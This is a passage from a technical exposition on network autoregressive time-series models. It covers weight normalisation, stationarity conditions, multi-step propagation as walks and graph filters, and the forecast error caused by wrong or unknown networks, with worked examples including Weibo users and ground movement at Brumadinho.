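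Forecasters who use the opposite convention for edges, as Krampe does by default, need to swap rows and columns before normalising the rows. If they normalise first, the columns of the final matrix sum to one instead of the rows. Krampe's trade weights avoid this problem because they are already shares of the receiving economy's trade.

The other two methods are harder to apply to directed graphs. The symmetric version requires choosing between in-degree and out-degree at each end of an edge. Dividing by the largest eigenvalue is impossible when the graph has no cycles, because all the eigenvalues are then zero. This happens, for example, when measuring stations along a river influence only those downstream.

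Row normalisation also needs the least information, since each row can be calculated from that node's own list of neighbours. Column normalisation requires knowing how many targets each source has. In surveys where respondents name their contacts, for example, researchers know how many contacts each respondent has but not how many each contact has. Even with row normalisation, a model that includes the contacts' own equations has to estimate their degrees, as *Network Autocorrelation Models with Egocentric Data* notes.

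### Why the coefficients must stay small

The one-lag pooled model is stationary only if the effect of every innovation eventually dies away. Row normalisation makes this easy to guarantee. Measure each value as a distance from its mean, and let M be the largest absolute value at any node today. No average of neighbours can exceed M in absolute value, so the expected value of any node tomorrow satisfies

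|β₁ × (neighbours' average) + β₂ × (own value)| ≤ |β₁|M + |β₂|M = (|β₁| + |β₂|)M.

If |β₁| + |β₂| is 0.9, the largest expected value shrinks by at least 10% at each step, and after ten steps it is at most 35% of M. This bound does not depend on the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues prove that the condition |β₁| + |β₂| < 1 still guarantees stationarity when the number of nodes grows without limit. Knight and colleagues also use the fact that the weights in a row sum to one. They prove that a model with several lags and neighbour stages is stationary if, for every node, the absolute values of all the coefficients sum to less than one.

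The same limit works for column normalisation, where the sum of the absolute values over all nodes replaces the largest value. It also works for symmetric normalisation of an undirected graph, because the resulting matrix has the same eigenvalues as the row-normalised one.

Knight and colleagues simulated a case where the condition fails. On the five-node graph, they used an own-lag coefficient of 0.2 and a network coefficient of 0.85, which sum to 1.05. In four successive blocks of 50 steps, the average over all nodes was about −121, −1,370, −15,726 and −180,319. Each average is roughly 11.5 times the one before, which matches growth of 5% per step over 50 steps.

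Without normalisation, the limit on β₁ depends on the graph. The coefficient matrix has eigenvalues β₁ν + β₂, where ν is any eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. For an undirected graph, these must all lie between −1 and 1, so if both coefficients are positive, β₁ must be less than (1 − β₂) divided by the largest ν. The table gives this limit for three kinds of graph when β₂ is 0.2.

| Graph with N nodes | Largest eigenvalue | Limit on β₁ with 5 nodes | Limit on β₁ with 101 nodes |
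|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, where each node has two neighbours | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Star, where one hub is linked to all the others | √(N − 1) | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Complete graph, where all nodes are linked | N − 1 | 0.2 | 0.008 |

Without normalisation, the range of coefficients that keep the model stable shrinks as the network grows only if nodes gain neighbours. This does not happen in a ring, where every node has two neighbours regardless of the network's size. In an undirected graph, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is at least the average number of neighbours, so a rising average is enough to lower the limit on the coefficient's size. A coefficient estimated on a small network might then make the model unstable on a larger one.

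Kelejian and Prucha suggest replacing the largest eigenvalue with a number that is quicker to compute, the smaller of the largest row sum and the largest column sum. This number is never below the largest eigenvalue. In the five-node graph it is 3 instead of 2.214, so the resulting limit on the coefficient is somewhat stricter than necessary.

In LNAR, the set of admissible coefficients also depends on the number of nodes when the network is unrestricted, so Krampe requires that the weights entering each node sum to at most one in absolute value. Coefficients are then admissible if, for each node, their absolute values sum to less than one by a fixed margin.

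Krampe's networks also change over time, and the argument about the largest value covers this case because it applies to each step separately. Checking the eigenvalues at each date would not be enough. Suppose node 1 influences node 2 with a coefficient of 2 at even dates, node 2 influences node 1 with a coefficient of 2 at odd dates, and there are no other effects. The eigenvalues are all zero at every date, yet a shock can pass back and forth between the nodes, doubling at each step.

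### A sufficient condition, not a necessary one

An autoregressive process on a fixed network can be stationary even when its coefficients sum to more than one. It is stationary exactly when all eigenvalues of the coefficient matrix are below one in absolute value. *A General Modeling Framework for Network Autoregressive Processes* (Yin, Safikhani and Michailidis, 2021) gives two examples with a pair of nodes that are each other's only neighbour.

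In one example, the own-lag coefficients are 1.5 at the first lag and −0.8 at the second, and both network coefficients are 0.1. The absolute values sum to 2.5, but the largest eigenvalue has an absolute value of 0.949. The two own-lag effects largely offset each other, which the sum of absolute values doesn't account for.

In the other example, the first node has an own-lag coefficient of 0.8 and a network coefficient of 0.1, and the second has 0.5 and 0.6. The second node's coefficients sum to 1.1, which breaks the condition, but the largest eigenvalue is only 0.937 because the first node responds only weakly to the second.

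For the one-lag model with shared coefficients, the condition is also necessary if β₁ and β₂ have the same sign and every node has a neighbour. This is because when all nodes have the same value, the neighbours' average equals that value, and each step multiplies it by β₁ + β₂. If the signs differ, whether the condition is necessary depends on the graph. On the five-node graph, β₁ = −0.5 and β₂ = 0.55 give a stationary model although their absolute values sum to 1.05, since the largest eigenvalue is about 0.98. On a pair of linked nodes, the same coefficients would give an explosive model.

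A forecaster whose estimates fail the simple condition should therefore calculate the eigenvalues before rejecting the model. With several lags, these are the eigenvalues of the companion matrix, which stacks the lags to write the model as a one-lag VAR.

### Right edges, wrong weights

The stationarity argument requires only that each row sums to one, not that the neighbours in it have equal weights. The weights can thus be wrong even if every edge is right. Liu and colleagues study this problem for networks with distances. In their model, GNARID, the weight of neighbour m in the equation for node n is

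wₙₘ = dₙₘ⁻ᵏ / (sum of dₙⱼ⁻ᵏ over the neighbours j of n), with k = λ,

where d is the distance and the exponent λ determines how quickly influence falls with distance. If λ is 0, all neighbours have equal weights, as in the model of Zhu and colleagues. The customary choice for GNAR models with distances is 1, and very large values leave only the nearest neighbour. For a node with neighbours at distances 1, 3, 5 and 10, which is an example from the paper, the weights are:

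| λ | Distance 1 | Distance 3 | Distance 5 | Distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.204 | 0.122 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

GNARID estimates λ from the series. For any fixed λ the model is linear, so Liu and colleagues fit it by least squares for each λ in a grid and keep the value with the smallest squared error. λ can be estimated this way only if at least one node has neighbours at different distances, since otherwise it has no effect on the weights.

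Estimates of the exponent λ are rather imprecise. With eight nodes and 1,000 dates, they had a standard deviation of 0.21 when the true value was 3 and the network coefficient was 0.55. The standard deviation rose to 0.53 in a model with two lags and weaker network coefficients. Estimates of the network coefficients had standard deviations of only 0.01 to 0.02.

To measure the effect on forecasts, Liu and colleagues generated random networks in which each possible edge was present with probability 1/2. They drew the distances from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and simulated a one-lag model with a true λ of 3 or 5. The network coefficient ranged from 0.15 to 0.89, and the own-lag coefficient was 0.9 minus the network coefficient. They used three combinations of T dates and N nodes, with 1,000 runs for each setting. In each run, they compared one-step forecasts using λ fixed at 1,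 the estimated λ and the true λ.

The table shows how much fixing λ at 1 increased the average squared error, relative to estimating it.

| Dates and nodes (T, N) | True λ | Network coefficient 0.15 | Network coefficient 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (300, 8) | 3 | 0.38% | 11.28% |
| (300, 16) | 3 | 0.53% | 14.84% |
| (50, 100) | 3 | 0.79% | 20.13% |
| (300, 8) | 5 | 0.69% | 20.53% |
| (300, 16) | 5 | 0.92% | 26.32% |
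| (50, 100) | 5 | 1.34% | 34.23% |

The estimates of λ were imprecise, but this had little effect on the error, which in every setting was within 0.05% of the error with the true exponent. With 300 dates, eight nodes and a true λ of 3, the estimated exponent gave the smaller error in 73.4% of runs at the weakest network effect and 99.8% at the strongest. With 100 nodes, it did so in at least 99.8% of runs at every strength of network effect.

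The loss was largest with 100 nodes and 50 dates, probably because each node has so many neighbours rather than because the record is short. A node has about 50 neighbours in these networks, compared with an average of 3.5 in the eight-node networks, so an exponent of 1 spreads much of the weight over dozens of distant nodes that hardly matter.

The theory in the paper explains why the network coefficient matters so much. The forecast with the wrong weights differs from the correct one by β times the difference between two weighted averages of the neighbours. The extra squared error is therefore proportional to β² if everything else stays the same. For the one-lag model with direct neighbours, Liu and colleagues prove that the extra error, summed over all nodes, lies between

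β² × S × (smallest eigenvalue of Γ) and β² × S × (largest eigenvalue of Γ),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the wrong and the true weights, and Γ is the covariance matrix of the series. For the node with neighbours at distances 1, 3, 5 and 10, using an exponent of 1 instead of 3 gives squared differences that sum to 0.163. If the neighbours' values are independent with variance v, the extra error is about 0.04v for a network coefficient of 0.5 and less than 0.004v for one of 0.15.

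The simulations roughly agree with this. Raising β from 0.15 to 0.89 multiplies β² by 35, and the losses in the table grew by a factor of 25 to 30. An exact match would be surprising, because the theory holds the other coefficients at their true values, whereas least squares could adjust them in the simulations to compensate for the wrong weights. The covariances between the series also change with β.

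Liu and colleagues calculated the theoretical extra error for an eight-node network with a true λ of 2 and found that it rises more steeply when the assumed exponent is too low than when it is too high. This is because lowering λ changes the weights more than raising it by the same amount. With neighbours at distances 1, 3, 5 and 10, lowering λ from 2 to 1 cuts the nearest neighbour's weight from 0.86 to 0.61, while raising it to 3 only increases the weight to 0.96.

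These experiments probably overstate the usual loss, because a network coefficient of 0.89 with an own-lag coefficient of 0.01 is extreme. The corresponding estimates for Weibo users were 0.09 and 0.78. When the network effect was weak, the loss from using the customary exponent was about 1% or less in most settings, even though the true exponent was three or five times as large.

### Ground movement at Brumadinho

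Liu and colleagues also applied the model to satellite measurements of a mining dam near Brumadinho, Brazil, whose collapse in January 2019 killed 270 people. The data are ground displacements at 220 points, measured every twelve days on 44 dates from August 2017 until shortly before the collapse. Liu and colleagues removed a linear trend for each of six zones, linked all points less than 145 metres apart, and made one-step forecasts for the last ten dates. All the network models used two lags and only direct neighbours.

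| Model | Squared forecast error, summed over points (10⁻³ m²) |
|---|---|
| GNARID, estimated λ | 3.49 |
| Autoregression with shared coefficients, no network | 3.70 |
| Network model with equal weights (λ = 0) | 3.70 |
| GNAR with λ = 1 | 3.70 |
| Separate autoregressions | 3.73 |
| Sparse VAR | 3.76 |

GNARID's error was 5.6% lower than the shared autoregression's, and it beat each of the other models at nine of the ten dates. The gain is small, since the typical error per point fell from about 4.1 to 4.0 millimetres. The sparse VAR fitted the past data best by far but gave the worst forecasts.

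The choice of λ changes the estimated coefficients far more than the forecasts. With λ fixed at 0 or 1, the network coefficients lay between −0.06 and 0.06, which would have led a forecaster to conclude that neighbours hardly matter. With the estimated λ, the network coefficients in one typical fit were 0.26 and 0.36, while both own-lag coefficients were at most 0.03. Poor weights can therefore make a network effect look negligible as well as distort it.

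The estimated exponent was between 12 and 13, but little can be inferred from it about how influence falls with physical distance, because distance in metres determined only which points were linked. Liu and colleagues based the weights on a measure of how much the distributions of two series differ, scaled to lie between 1 and 2. On this scale, an exponent of 1 gives one neighbour at most twice the weight of another, which is almost equal weighting, while an exponent of 12.4 allows a ratio of more than 5,000. Comparing the estimate with the customary exponent is therefore less informative than it seems. The weights also come partly from the series themselves rather than from outside information.

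Using only the nearest neighbour on this scale gave an error of 3.66, little better than equal weights, so the more distant neighbours carried some information. Giving each zone its own coefficients lowered the error slightly, to 3.45. When each zone had a separate model that ignored neighbours in other zones, the error rose to 3.57.

All these forecasts are one step ahead. Liu and colleagues leave longer horizons to future research, but expect the effect of better weights at those horizons to depend on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the companion matrix.

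## The normalised matrix as a propagation operator over several steps

In the pooled model, nodes more than one edge away from a given node cannot affect its one-step forecast, but they can affect its longer-range forecasts. With all values measured from their long-run means, recursive forecasting multiplies by G = β₁W + β₂I at each step, so the forecast h steps ahead is Gʰ times today's values. Each multiplication lets influence cross at most one more edge, and the sizes of β₁ and β₂ determine how much influence crosses.

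### How far influence travels in h steps

Each factor G offers two options: β₁W moves to the neighbours, and β₂I stays at the node. Multiplying out h factors gives

Gʰ = sum over k from 0 to h of C(h,k) β₁ᵏ β₂ʰ⁻ᵏ Wᵏ

where C(h,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the h steps cross an edge. For two steps, this is G² = β₂²I + 2β₁β₂W + β₁²W².

A walk is a route along edges that may visit the same node more than once, and its weight is the product of the weights of its edges. The entry in row i and column j of Wᵏ is the total weight of all k-edge walks from i to j. Mlikota (2022), in *Dynamic Innovation Transmission Through Networks*, gives an example in which unit 3 responds to unit 2 with a weight of 0.9 and unit 2 responds to unit 1 with a weight of 0.7, but unit 3 does not respond to unit 1 directly. A shock to unit 1 therefore first reaches unit 3 after two periods, and the walk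 from 3 through 2 to 1 has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

When W is row-normalised, the weights of all k-edge walks from a node sum to one. Row i of Wᵏ therefore gives a weighted average of the values at the nodes where the walks from i end, and each row of Gʰ sums to (β₁ + β₂)ʰ.

The table divides this total by the number of edges crossed, for forecasts four steps ahead. It uses the estimates for the Weibo users and, as an example of a large network effect, the first-lag coefficients that Knight and colleagues estimated on the five-node graph. (Their model also has a second lag, which the table ignores.)

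| Edges crossed | β₁ = 0.09, β₂ = 0.78 (Weibo) | β₁ = 0.503, β₂ = 0.206 (five-node graph) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| Total | 0.573 | 0.253 |

If all Weibo users were one unit above their means today, the forecast for four weeks from now would be 0.573 units above. About 65% of that comes from the user's own value without crossing an edge, 30% comes through one edge, and less than 6% comes through two or more. After h weeks, the one-edge weight is hβ₁/β₂ times the weight that crosses no edges, so it becomes larger only in the ninth week, when the total has fallen to 0.29. When the network effect is weak, the rest of the network starts to matter only after the forecast has returned most of the way to the mean.

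With the larger network effect, 92% of the weight crosses at least two edges within four steps. In the four-step forecast for E, whose only neighbour is A, A's current value has a weight of 0.087, D's has 0.064 and E's own has 0.055. With the Weibo coefficients on the same graph, E's own value would have a weight of 0.385 and D's would have 0.015.

A similar shift occurs in spatial models where all locations influence each other at the same date. Martellosio (2009), in *Some Correlation Properties of Spatial Autoregressions*, shows that short walks account for most of the correlation between locations when the coefficient is small, and that longer walks matter more as it grows. Two locations with a strong direct link may then be less correlated than two with a weaker one, so one cannot tell from the weight matrix alone which pairs are most correlated.

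### The random-walk reading

The entries in each row of W are nonnegative and sum to one, so they can serve as probabilities. Zhu and colleagues treat W as the transition matrix of a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. If a walker starts at node i, the node to be forecast, and moves to a neighbour at each step with these probabilities, the entry in row i and column j of Wᵏ is the probability that it is at node j after k steps. The walker moves against the direction of influence, from the node that receives the influence back to the nodes where it began.

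When the coefficients are positive, the forecast can be written in terms of a walker that moves with probability β₁/(β₁ + β₂) at each step and otherwise stays put. The h-step forecast is (β₁ + β₂)ʰ times the expected value today at the node where the walker ends up. Over four steps, the walker makes an average of 0.4 moves with the Weibo coefficients and 2.8 with the larger network effect.

The walker's starting point eventually stops affecting where it is likely to be, provided that it can get from any node to any other and that its returns to a node are not limited to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. In an undirected graph, the probability of finding it at a node is then proportional to the node's number of neighbours. On the five-node graph, this probability is 0.3 for D, 0.2 each for A, B and C, and 0.1 for E. Forecasts for the distant future are therefore nearly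 the same for all nodes, and D's current value counts three times as much in them as E's. Zhu and colleagues assume that the squares of these probabilities sum to nearly zero in a large network, which rules out cases where a few users dominate everyone else's forecasts.

Influence also travels further when its effects are summed over time. Zhu and colleagues consider a campaign that raises some users' activity by amounts Δ at one date. The effect after t steps is GᵗΔ, and the sum over all dates is (I − G)⁻¹Δ. With the Weibo coefficients, a one-unit boost to one user produces an average total of 7.7 units across all users and weeks. Of this total, 59% never crosses an edge, 24% crosses one, and 17% crosses two or more.

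Zhu and colleagues identify the most influential users without inverting a huge matrix by using an approximation that counts only walks of at most one edge. It ranks users by their column sums in W, which are high for users whose followers are numerous and follow few others. On Weibo, the top 26% of users had about 80% of the total. The approximation misses the 17% of influence that travels further, but in simulations it gave much the same ranking as the exact calculation.

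### Walks and stages

A two-edge walk can end at a stage-2 neighbour, at a direct neighbour or back at its starting node. From B, whose neighbours are C and D, W² puts weights of 5/12 on B itself, 1/4 on D, 1/6 on C and 1/6 on A, the only stage-2 neighbour of B. The walk can end at C or D because they are linked to each other.

In the GNAR model of Knight and colleagues, the stage-2 term for B is therefore A's value alone, with its own coefficient. Walks enter a forecast through repeated multiplication, which adds no coefficients beyond β₁ and β₂.

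Returns to the start are common only when nodes have few neighbours. In an undirected graph, the weight of two-edge returns to a node is the average of 1/(number of neighbours) over its neighbours. This is 1/2 for E, but would be 1/50 if every node had 50 neighbours. LeSage and Pace (2011), in *Pitfalls in Higher Order Model Extensions of Basic Spatial Regression Methodology*, point out that the squares of symmetric weight matrices have large diagonal entries because of these returns. The squares of two unrelated matrices can therefore resemble each other.

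Spatial statisticians have long distinguished between the two ideas. *Efficient Algorithms for Constructing Proper Higher-Order Spatial Lag Operators* (Anselin and Smirnov, 1996) extended earlier work on finding higher-order neighbours without redundant and circular paths. In PySAL, a Python library for spatial analysis, the function for higher-order neighbours uses the shortest path by default, as GNAR does, but users can choose to count any path of length k instead.

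Walks describe influence better if it crosses only one edge per time step, while stages are more suitable if distant nodes have an effect within a single step. The wind-speed model with five stages at the first lag is probably an example of the latter, since weather can pass several stations between two measurements. Stage coefficients can also differ in sign, so direct neighbours can raise a value while more distant ones lower it.

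Distant effects can also appear within one step when units interact more often than they are observed. Mlikota models the two frequencies separately and applies the model to monthly output in 23 US manufacturing sectors. In the preferred version, sectors turn inputs into outputs every ten days, so several rounds of influence take place between two observations. A shock takes 40 days to pass fully from a supplier to its direct customer. A productivity shock in nonmetallic minerals, near the top of the supply chain, takes longer to show its full effect on total output than one in furniture, although their long-run effects are similar.

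If a one-lag pooled process takes two steps between observations, the data follow G², in which β₁²W² is the part that crosses two edges. With the larger network effect on the five-node graph, the stage-2 coefficient is 0.127 for D in E's equation but 0.042 for A in B's equation, because more of the walks from B end at nearer nodes. GNAR uses one coefficient for both, so it cannot match both values. Stage terms can therefore capture influence that travels several edges between observations, but usually only approximately.

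Additional lags have the opposite effect and slow the walk down. In Mlikota's model without own-lag terms, the response at horizon h involves only walks of h edges if there is one lag. With p lags, it involves walks from h/p (rounded up) to h edges long. With two lags, for example, a shock may have crossed two, three or four edges after four steps. The pooled model already includes shorter walks with a single lag, because its own-lag term lets a shock stay at a node.

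### Common movements and differences between nodes

The eigenvectors of W give another way to understand Gʰ. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the nodes that averaging over neighbours only rescales, by a factor equal to its eigenvalue ν. G multiplies this pattern by β₁ν + β₂ at each step, so Gʰ multiplies it by (β₁ν + β₂)ʰ.

Under row normalisation, the pattern with the same value at every node has an eigenvalue of 1, so a movement common to all nodes decays at the rate β₁ + β₂, regardless of the graph. The graph affects only how quickly differences between nodes disappear. For the five-node graph, the patterns and the shares that remain after four steps are:

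| Pattern | ν | Left with Weibo coefficients | Left with larger network effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes equal | 1 | 0.573 | 0.253 |
| A and E against B, C and D | 0.654 | 0.495 | 0.082 |
| A and D against B, C and E | −0.297 | 0.322 | 0.000 |
| B against C | −0.5 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| A, B and C against D and E | −0.857 | 0.244 | 0.003 |

Differences between A and E at one end of the graph and the triangle of B, C and D at the other, two parts with few links between them, last longest. Differences between direct neighbours disappear faster. With the larger network effect, little except the common movement remains after four steps, so the forecasts for all nodes are close together. With the Weibo coefficients, all the patterns fade at fairly similar rates because each node mostly follows its own past.

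Differences between nodes can last much longer than the common movement when the network effect is negative. With β₁ = −0.5 and β₂ = 0.55, the coefficients from the earlier stationarity example, the common movement shrinks to 5% in one step, while the last pattern in the table keeps about 98%. If the graph has separate components, each has its own common movement, and the difference between components decays no faster than β₁ + β₂. The result for equal values also depends on row normalisation. With symmetric normalisation and positive coefficients, the slowest pattern has values proportional to the square root of each node's number of neighbours, so D's value would be 1.7 times E's.

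### The forecast as a graph filter

Engineers who work with data on graphs call this kind of operator a graph filter. *Online Graph Topology Learning via Time-Vertex Adaptive Filters* (2024) defines a graph filter as a polynomial in the graph's matrix, h₀I + h₁W + … + h_L Wᴸ, where the order L is how many edges away the filter reaches. G is a filter of order 1, and Gʰ is a filter of order h whose h + 1 coefficients are all determined by β₁ and β₂.

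Filters on the same graph commute, which means that the order in which they are applied makes no difference. Averaging today's values over neighbours and then forecasting gives the same result as forecasting first and then averaging. *Discrete Signal Processing on Graphs* (2012) proves that polynomials are the only linear filters with this property. (This requires that no eigenvalue of the matrix has more than one independent eigenvector.)

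Graph filters fall between the pooled model and a model with a coefficient for every edge in flexibility. Mei and Moura (2015), in *Signal Processing on Graphs*, estimate a directed graph from many time series, and their later work uses what they call a causal graph process. *Efficient structure learning with automatic sparsity selection for causal graph processes* (2019) describes this process as one whose coefficient matrix at lag l is a polynomial of degree l in the adjacency matrix. Influence can then cross one edge in one time step, two edges in two, and so on. The one-lag pooled model is a special case.

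Isufi, Loukas and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting Time Series with VARMA Recursions on Graphs*, object to this link between edges and time steps. They argue that it may help in learning a graph but harms forecasts because it ignores other dependence between nodes. They instead let the polynomial at each lag have any degree. They are clearly right about the process that takes two steps between observations, because a model that allows only one edge at the first lag cannot reproduce G², while a second-degree polynomial reproduces it exactly with three coefficients.

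Isufi and colleagues reported that their methods forecast better than both ordinary and other graph-based methods on temperature records, a moving three-dimensional model of a dog, and an epidemic spreading through a flight network. Their methods differ from the others in several respects, so the results do not show how much the longer reach contributed.

Their more general model also includes past innovations, which makes it a vector autoregressive moving-average (VARMA) model. They fit it by splitting the data into patterns like those in the table above. Each pattern follows its own model for a single time series, so N small problems replace one large one. The patterns are the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, which is the diagonal matrix of each node's number of neighbours minus the adjacency matrix. W has the same eigenvectors when all nodes have the same number of neighbours.

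In the pooled model, β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly every pattern fades. The model of Isufi and colleagues can give each pattern a different rate, but it needs more coefficients. It also requires an undirected graph and assumes that the patterns are uncorrelated. Isufi and colleagues acknowledge that real data rarely satisfy this assumption exactly.

### The forecast error when the graph is known

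Suppose that the graph is fixed and the forecaster knows it, along with the coefficients. If μ is the list of long-run means, the forecast made at date t for h steps ahead is

μ + Gʰ(Yₜ − μ).

Its error has the form given earlier for a one-lag VAR, with G as the coefficient matrix. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the innovations at one date, the covariance matrix of the forecast errors is

Σ + GΣG′ + G²Σ(G²)′ + … + Gʰ⁻¹Σ(Gʰ⁻¹)′

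where the prime swaps rows and columns. The diagonal contains the smallest possible mean squared error for each node.

A node's position in the graph affects its forecast error at longer horizons. On the five-node graph with the larger network effect and independent innovations of variance 1, the smallest possible mean squared error for D is 1.13 at two steps and 1.22 at four, while for E it is 1.30 and 1.42. D averages over three neighbours, whose innovations partly cancel out, but E receives the full effect of A's innovations.

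The errors of different nodes also become correlated. D and E have no edge between them, but both respond to A, so a surprise at A makes both forecasts err in the same direction. At two steps, the covariance of their errors is 0.084. Martellosio similarly explains that two places in a spatial model can be correlated because walks from both lead to a common source, even if no walk leads from one to the other. A forecaster who needs the uncertainty of a total, such as the combined growth of several economies, has to include these covariances.

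For nodes with many neighbours, the multi-step forecast error depends heavily on whether the innovations are independent across nodes. With the Weibo coefficients, an innovation variance of 1 and about 50 neighbours per user, the four-step squared error is about 2.20 if they are independent. This is almost the same as with no network effect, because the innovations of 50 neighbours largely cancel out when averaged. If every user receives the same innovation, the error rises to 2.76.

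These figures exclude the error from estimating the coefficients, which grows relative to the forecast as the horizon lengthens. If the true sum β₁ + β₂ is 0.87 and the estimate is 0.85, the forecast of a common movement is 2% too small at one step and 9% too small at four.

### When the graph changes

If the graph changes over time, each step has its own matrix, Gₜ = β₁Wₜ + β₂I. The h-step forecast then uses a product of different matrices instead of a power:

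μ + Gₜ₊ₕ₋₁ … Gₜ₊₁Gₜ(Yₜ − μ).

This form assumes that the means stay constant, as they do when all nodes have the same constant term and at least one neighbour at every date. Krampe derives the corresponding product for the more general edge-wise model.

The order of the matrices now matters. Suppose node 2 follows node 3 on Monday and node 1 follows node 2 on Tuesday, with no other edges on either day. If β₁ is 0.5, node 3's value on Monday has a weight of 0.25 in the forecast of node 1 for Wednesday. If the two edges appear in the opposite order, the weight is zero, because node 2's value reaches node 1 before node 3's value reaches node 2. A walk must therefore use edges in the order they appear. The matrices of different dates also generally have different eigenvectors, so the forecaster can no longer split the data into patterns that evolve separately.

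The best forecast depends on how the networks at successive dates are related, so their average is not an adequate substitute. In the example, the average network has both edges at half their weight on both days, which gives node 3 a weight of 0.0625. Suppose the forecaster knows only that each edge has an even chance of being the one present on a given day. The expected weight of node 3 is then 0.125 if the edges always alternate, zero if the same edge stays for both days, and 0.0625 only if the two days are independent. The average network is the same in all three cases.

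Krampe gives an example of how a changing network can also mislead someone who looks only at the series. Node 3 responds to the previous value of either node 1, which averages 10, or node 2, which averages −10. The edge in use has a 95% probability of staying the same from one date to the next. Node 3 does not depend on its own past, but its values stay high or low for long periods because the same edge tends to stay in use. With 500 observations, the correlations suggest that the three series are unrelated and that the third depends on its own past.

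Some features of the forecast do not depend on how the graph changes. As long as every node has a neighbour at each date, row normalisation means that a common movement still shrinks by a factor of β₁ + β₂ at every step. The weight on paths that never leave the node is still β₂ʰ. With the Weibo coefficients, the total weight at four steps is 0.573. Of this, 0.370 would be the same for any sequence of networks, and changes in the graph could only redistribute the remaining 0.203.

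Calculating that remainder requires the network at every step from the forecast date to the step before the target date. In Krampe's set-up, the observations of the series run to date n, but those of the network run only to n − 1. A four-step forecast therefore requires four networks not yet observed, those for dates n to n + 3, and even a one-step forecast requires the network for date n.

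## What it means for the graph to be unknown, and what an error in it costs

An unknown graph can mean that the forecaster has recorded every past network and lacks only the future ones, has never seen the network, or has a graph but doubts that influence follows it. A forecaster in the first case is much better placed than one in the second. The three cases produce different errors, and correcting them requires different data.

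### Future, hidden and stand-in networks

When a network changes over time, the forecaster may know its past but must predict its future, as with the trade figures in Krampe's GDP forecasts. The forecaster can still estimate the coefficients using the correct past networks, so error in the graph comes only from predicting future ones. With a longer record, the forecaster can estimate more precisely how often edges appear and disappear, but which edges will change next is still partly random.

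A hidden network is fixed but unrecorded, so the forecaster has to infer it from the series. Knight and colleagues had growth figures for 35 countries but no graph. The 595 pairs of countries allow about 10¹⁷⁹ undirected graphs, so they generated 10,000 at random and kept the one that best predicted a single year. They wanted a graph that helps prediction and did not try to recover a true one. If a true network exists, a longer record makes it easier to find, because each further date adds evidence about which series move before which.

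A recorded network may be only a stand-in for the routes that influence takes. *State-Space Modeling of Time-Varying Spillovers on Networks* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2025) models monthly burglaries in 552 Chicago neighbourhoods and links those that share a border, but burglars may well follow bus lines instead. More months of data would not correct the graph unless the data can change its weights, as they can in GNARID through the distance exponent. Even a complete record of social ties can be a stand-in. Wu and Leng (2023), in *A Random Graph-based Autoregressive Model for Networked Time Series*, point out that people tend to connect with others like themselves, so two linked users may behave alike without influencing each other.

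When the network is hidden or replaced by a stand-in, the wrong graph also enters the regression. Least squares then fits the coefficients to averages over the wrong neighbours, which changes the coefficients but can offset some of the error the wrong graph causes.

These cases can overlap. Krampe's trade shares are also a stand-in, since a slump can spread through banks or commodity prices as well as through trade. If a forecast that uses predicted trade shares is wrong, the shares may have been predicted badly, or trade may be the wrong channel.

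### The excess error one step ahead

The excess error is the mean squared error of a forecast with an estimated network minus that of a forecast with the true one. Let X be the list of today's values, and let tomorrow's values be c + GX + ε. With the true constants and the true matrix, the forecast is c + GX and its error is ε. If the forecaster uses Ĝ instead of G, the error becomes

ε − (Ĝ − G)X.

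The expected sum of its squares over all nodes has three parts:

E[ε′ε] − 2E[ε′(Ĝ − G)X] + E[X′(Ĝ − G)′(Ĝ − G)X].

The first part is the error of the known-network forecast. The middle part is zero because tomorrow's innovations have mean zero and are independent of everything up to today, including Ĝ. *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes* (2012) uses the same split for a single series with estimated coefficients. What remains is the excess error:

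excess = trace of (Ĝ − G) M (Ĝ − G)′, with M = E[XX′].

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, each of which is the excess error of one node. Entry (i, j) of M is the average product of the values at nodes i and j, which equals their covariance plus the product of their means. Liu and colleagues derive the same expression for wrong weights in a pooled model without constants, where Ĝ − G = β₁(Ŵ − W).

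Replacing XX′ by its average M also assumes that Ĝ is independent of X, the values from which the forecast starts. (If Ĝ is random, the excess is the trace averaged over the possible values of Ĝ.) The assumption would hold if the forecaster estimated the graph from one run of the process and then forecast another, unrelated run. In practice there is only one run, and the forecaster infers a hidden graph from data that include today's values. A recorded network may also depend on the series, since growth affects trade.

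*Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes* warns against assuming that results for the two-run case also hold for the one-run case. But *Prediction of long memory processes on same-realisation* (2007), citing earlier work by Ing and Wei and by Kunitomo and Yamamoto, notes that the approximate squared error is the same in both cases for series whose correlations die away quickly, as they do in a stationary autoregression. These results concern single series. They are less reassuring when thousands of graphs have been searched on a short record, because the search may favour edges that happen to fit the latest observations.

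### One wrong edge

In the five-node graph, suppose the forecaster replaces E's only neighbour, A, with D and gets everything else right. With a network effect of 0.503, Ĝ − G then has only two nonzero entries, both in row E: −0.503 under A and 0.503 under D. The excess error is

0.503² × E[(X_A − X_D)²] = 0.253 × E[(X_A − X_D)²].

The excess error from the mistake depends on how much A and D differ. If they are uncorrelated, with equal means and variances of 1, the average squared difference is 2 and the excess is 0.51. If their correlation is 0.9, the average squared difference is 0.2 and the excess falls to 0.05, so D is nearly as good a predictor as A. If their means also differ by 10, the average squared difference grows by 100 and the excess by about 25.

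Other mistakes about E's neighbours affect forecast accuracy by different amounts. The table assumes that all series have mean zero and variance 1, and that the forecaster uses row normalisation and the true coefficients.

| Neighbours assumed for E | Excess if A and D are uncorrelated | Excess if their correlation is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| D instead of A | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| A and D | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |

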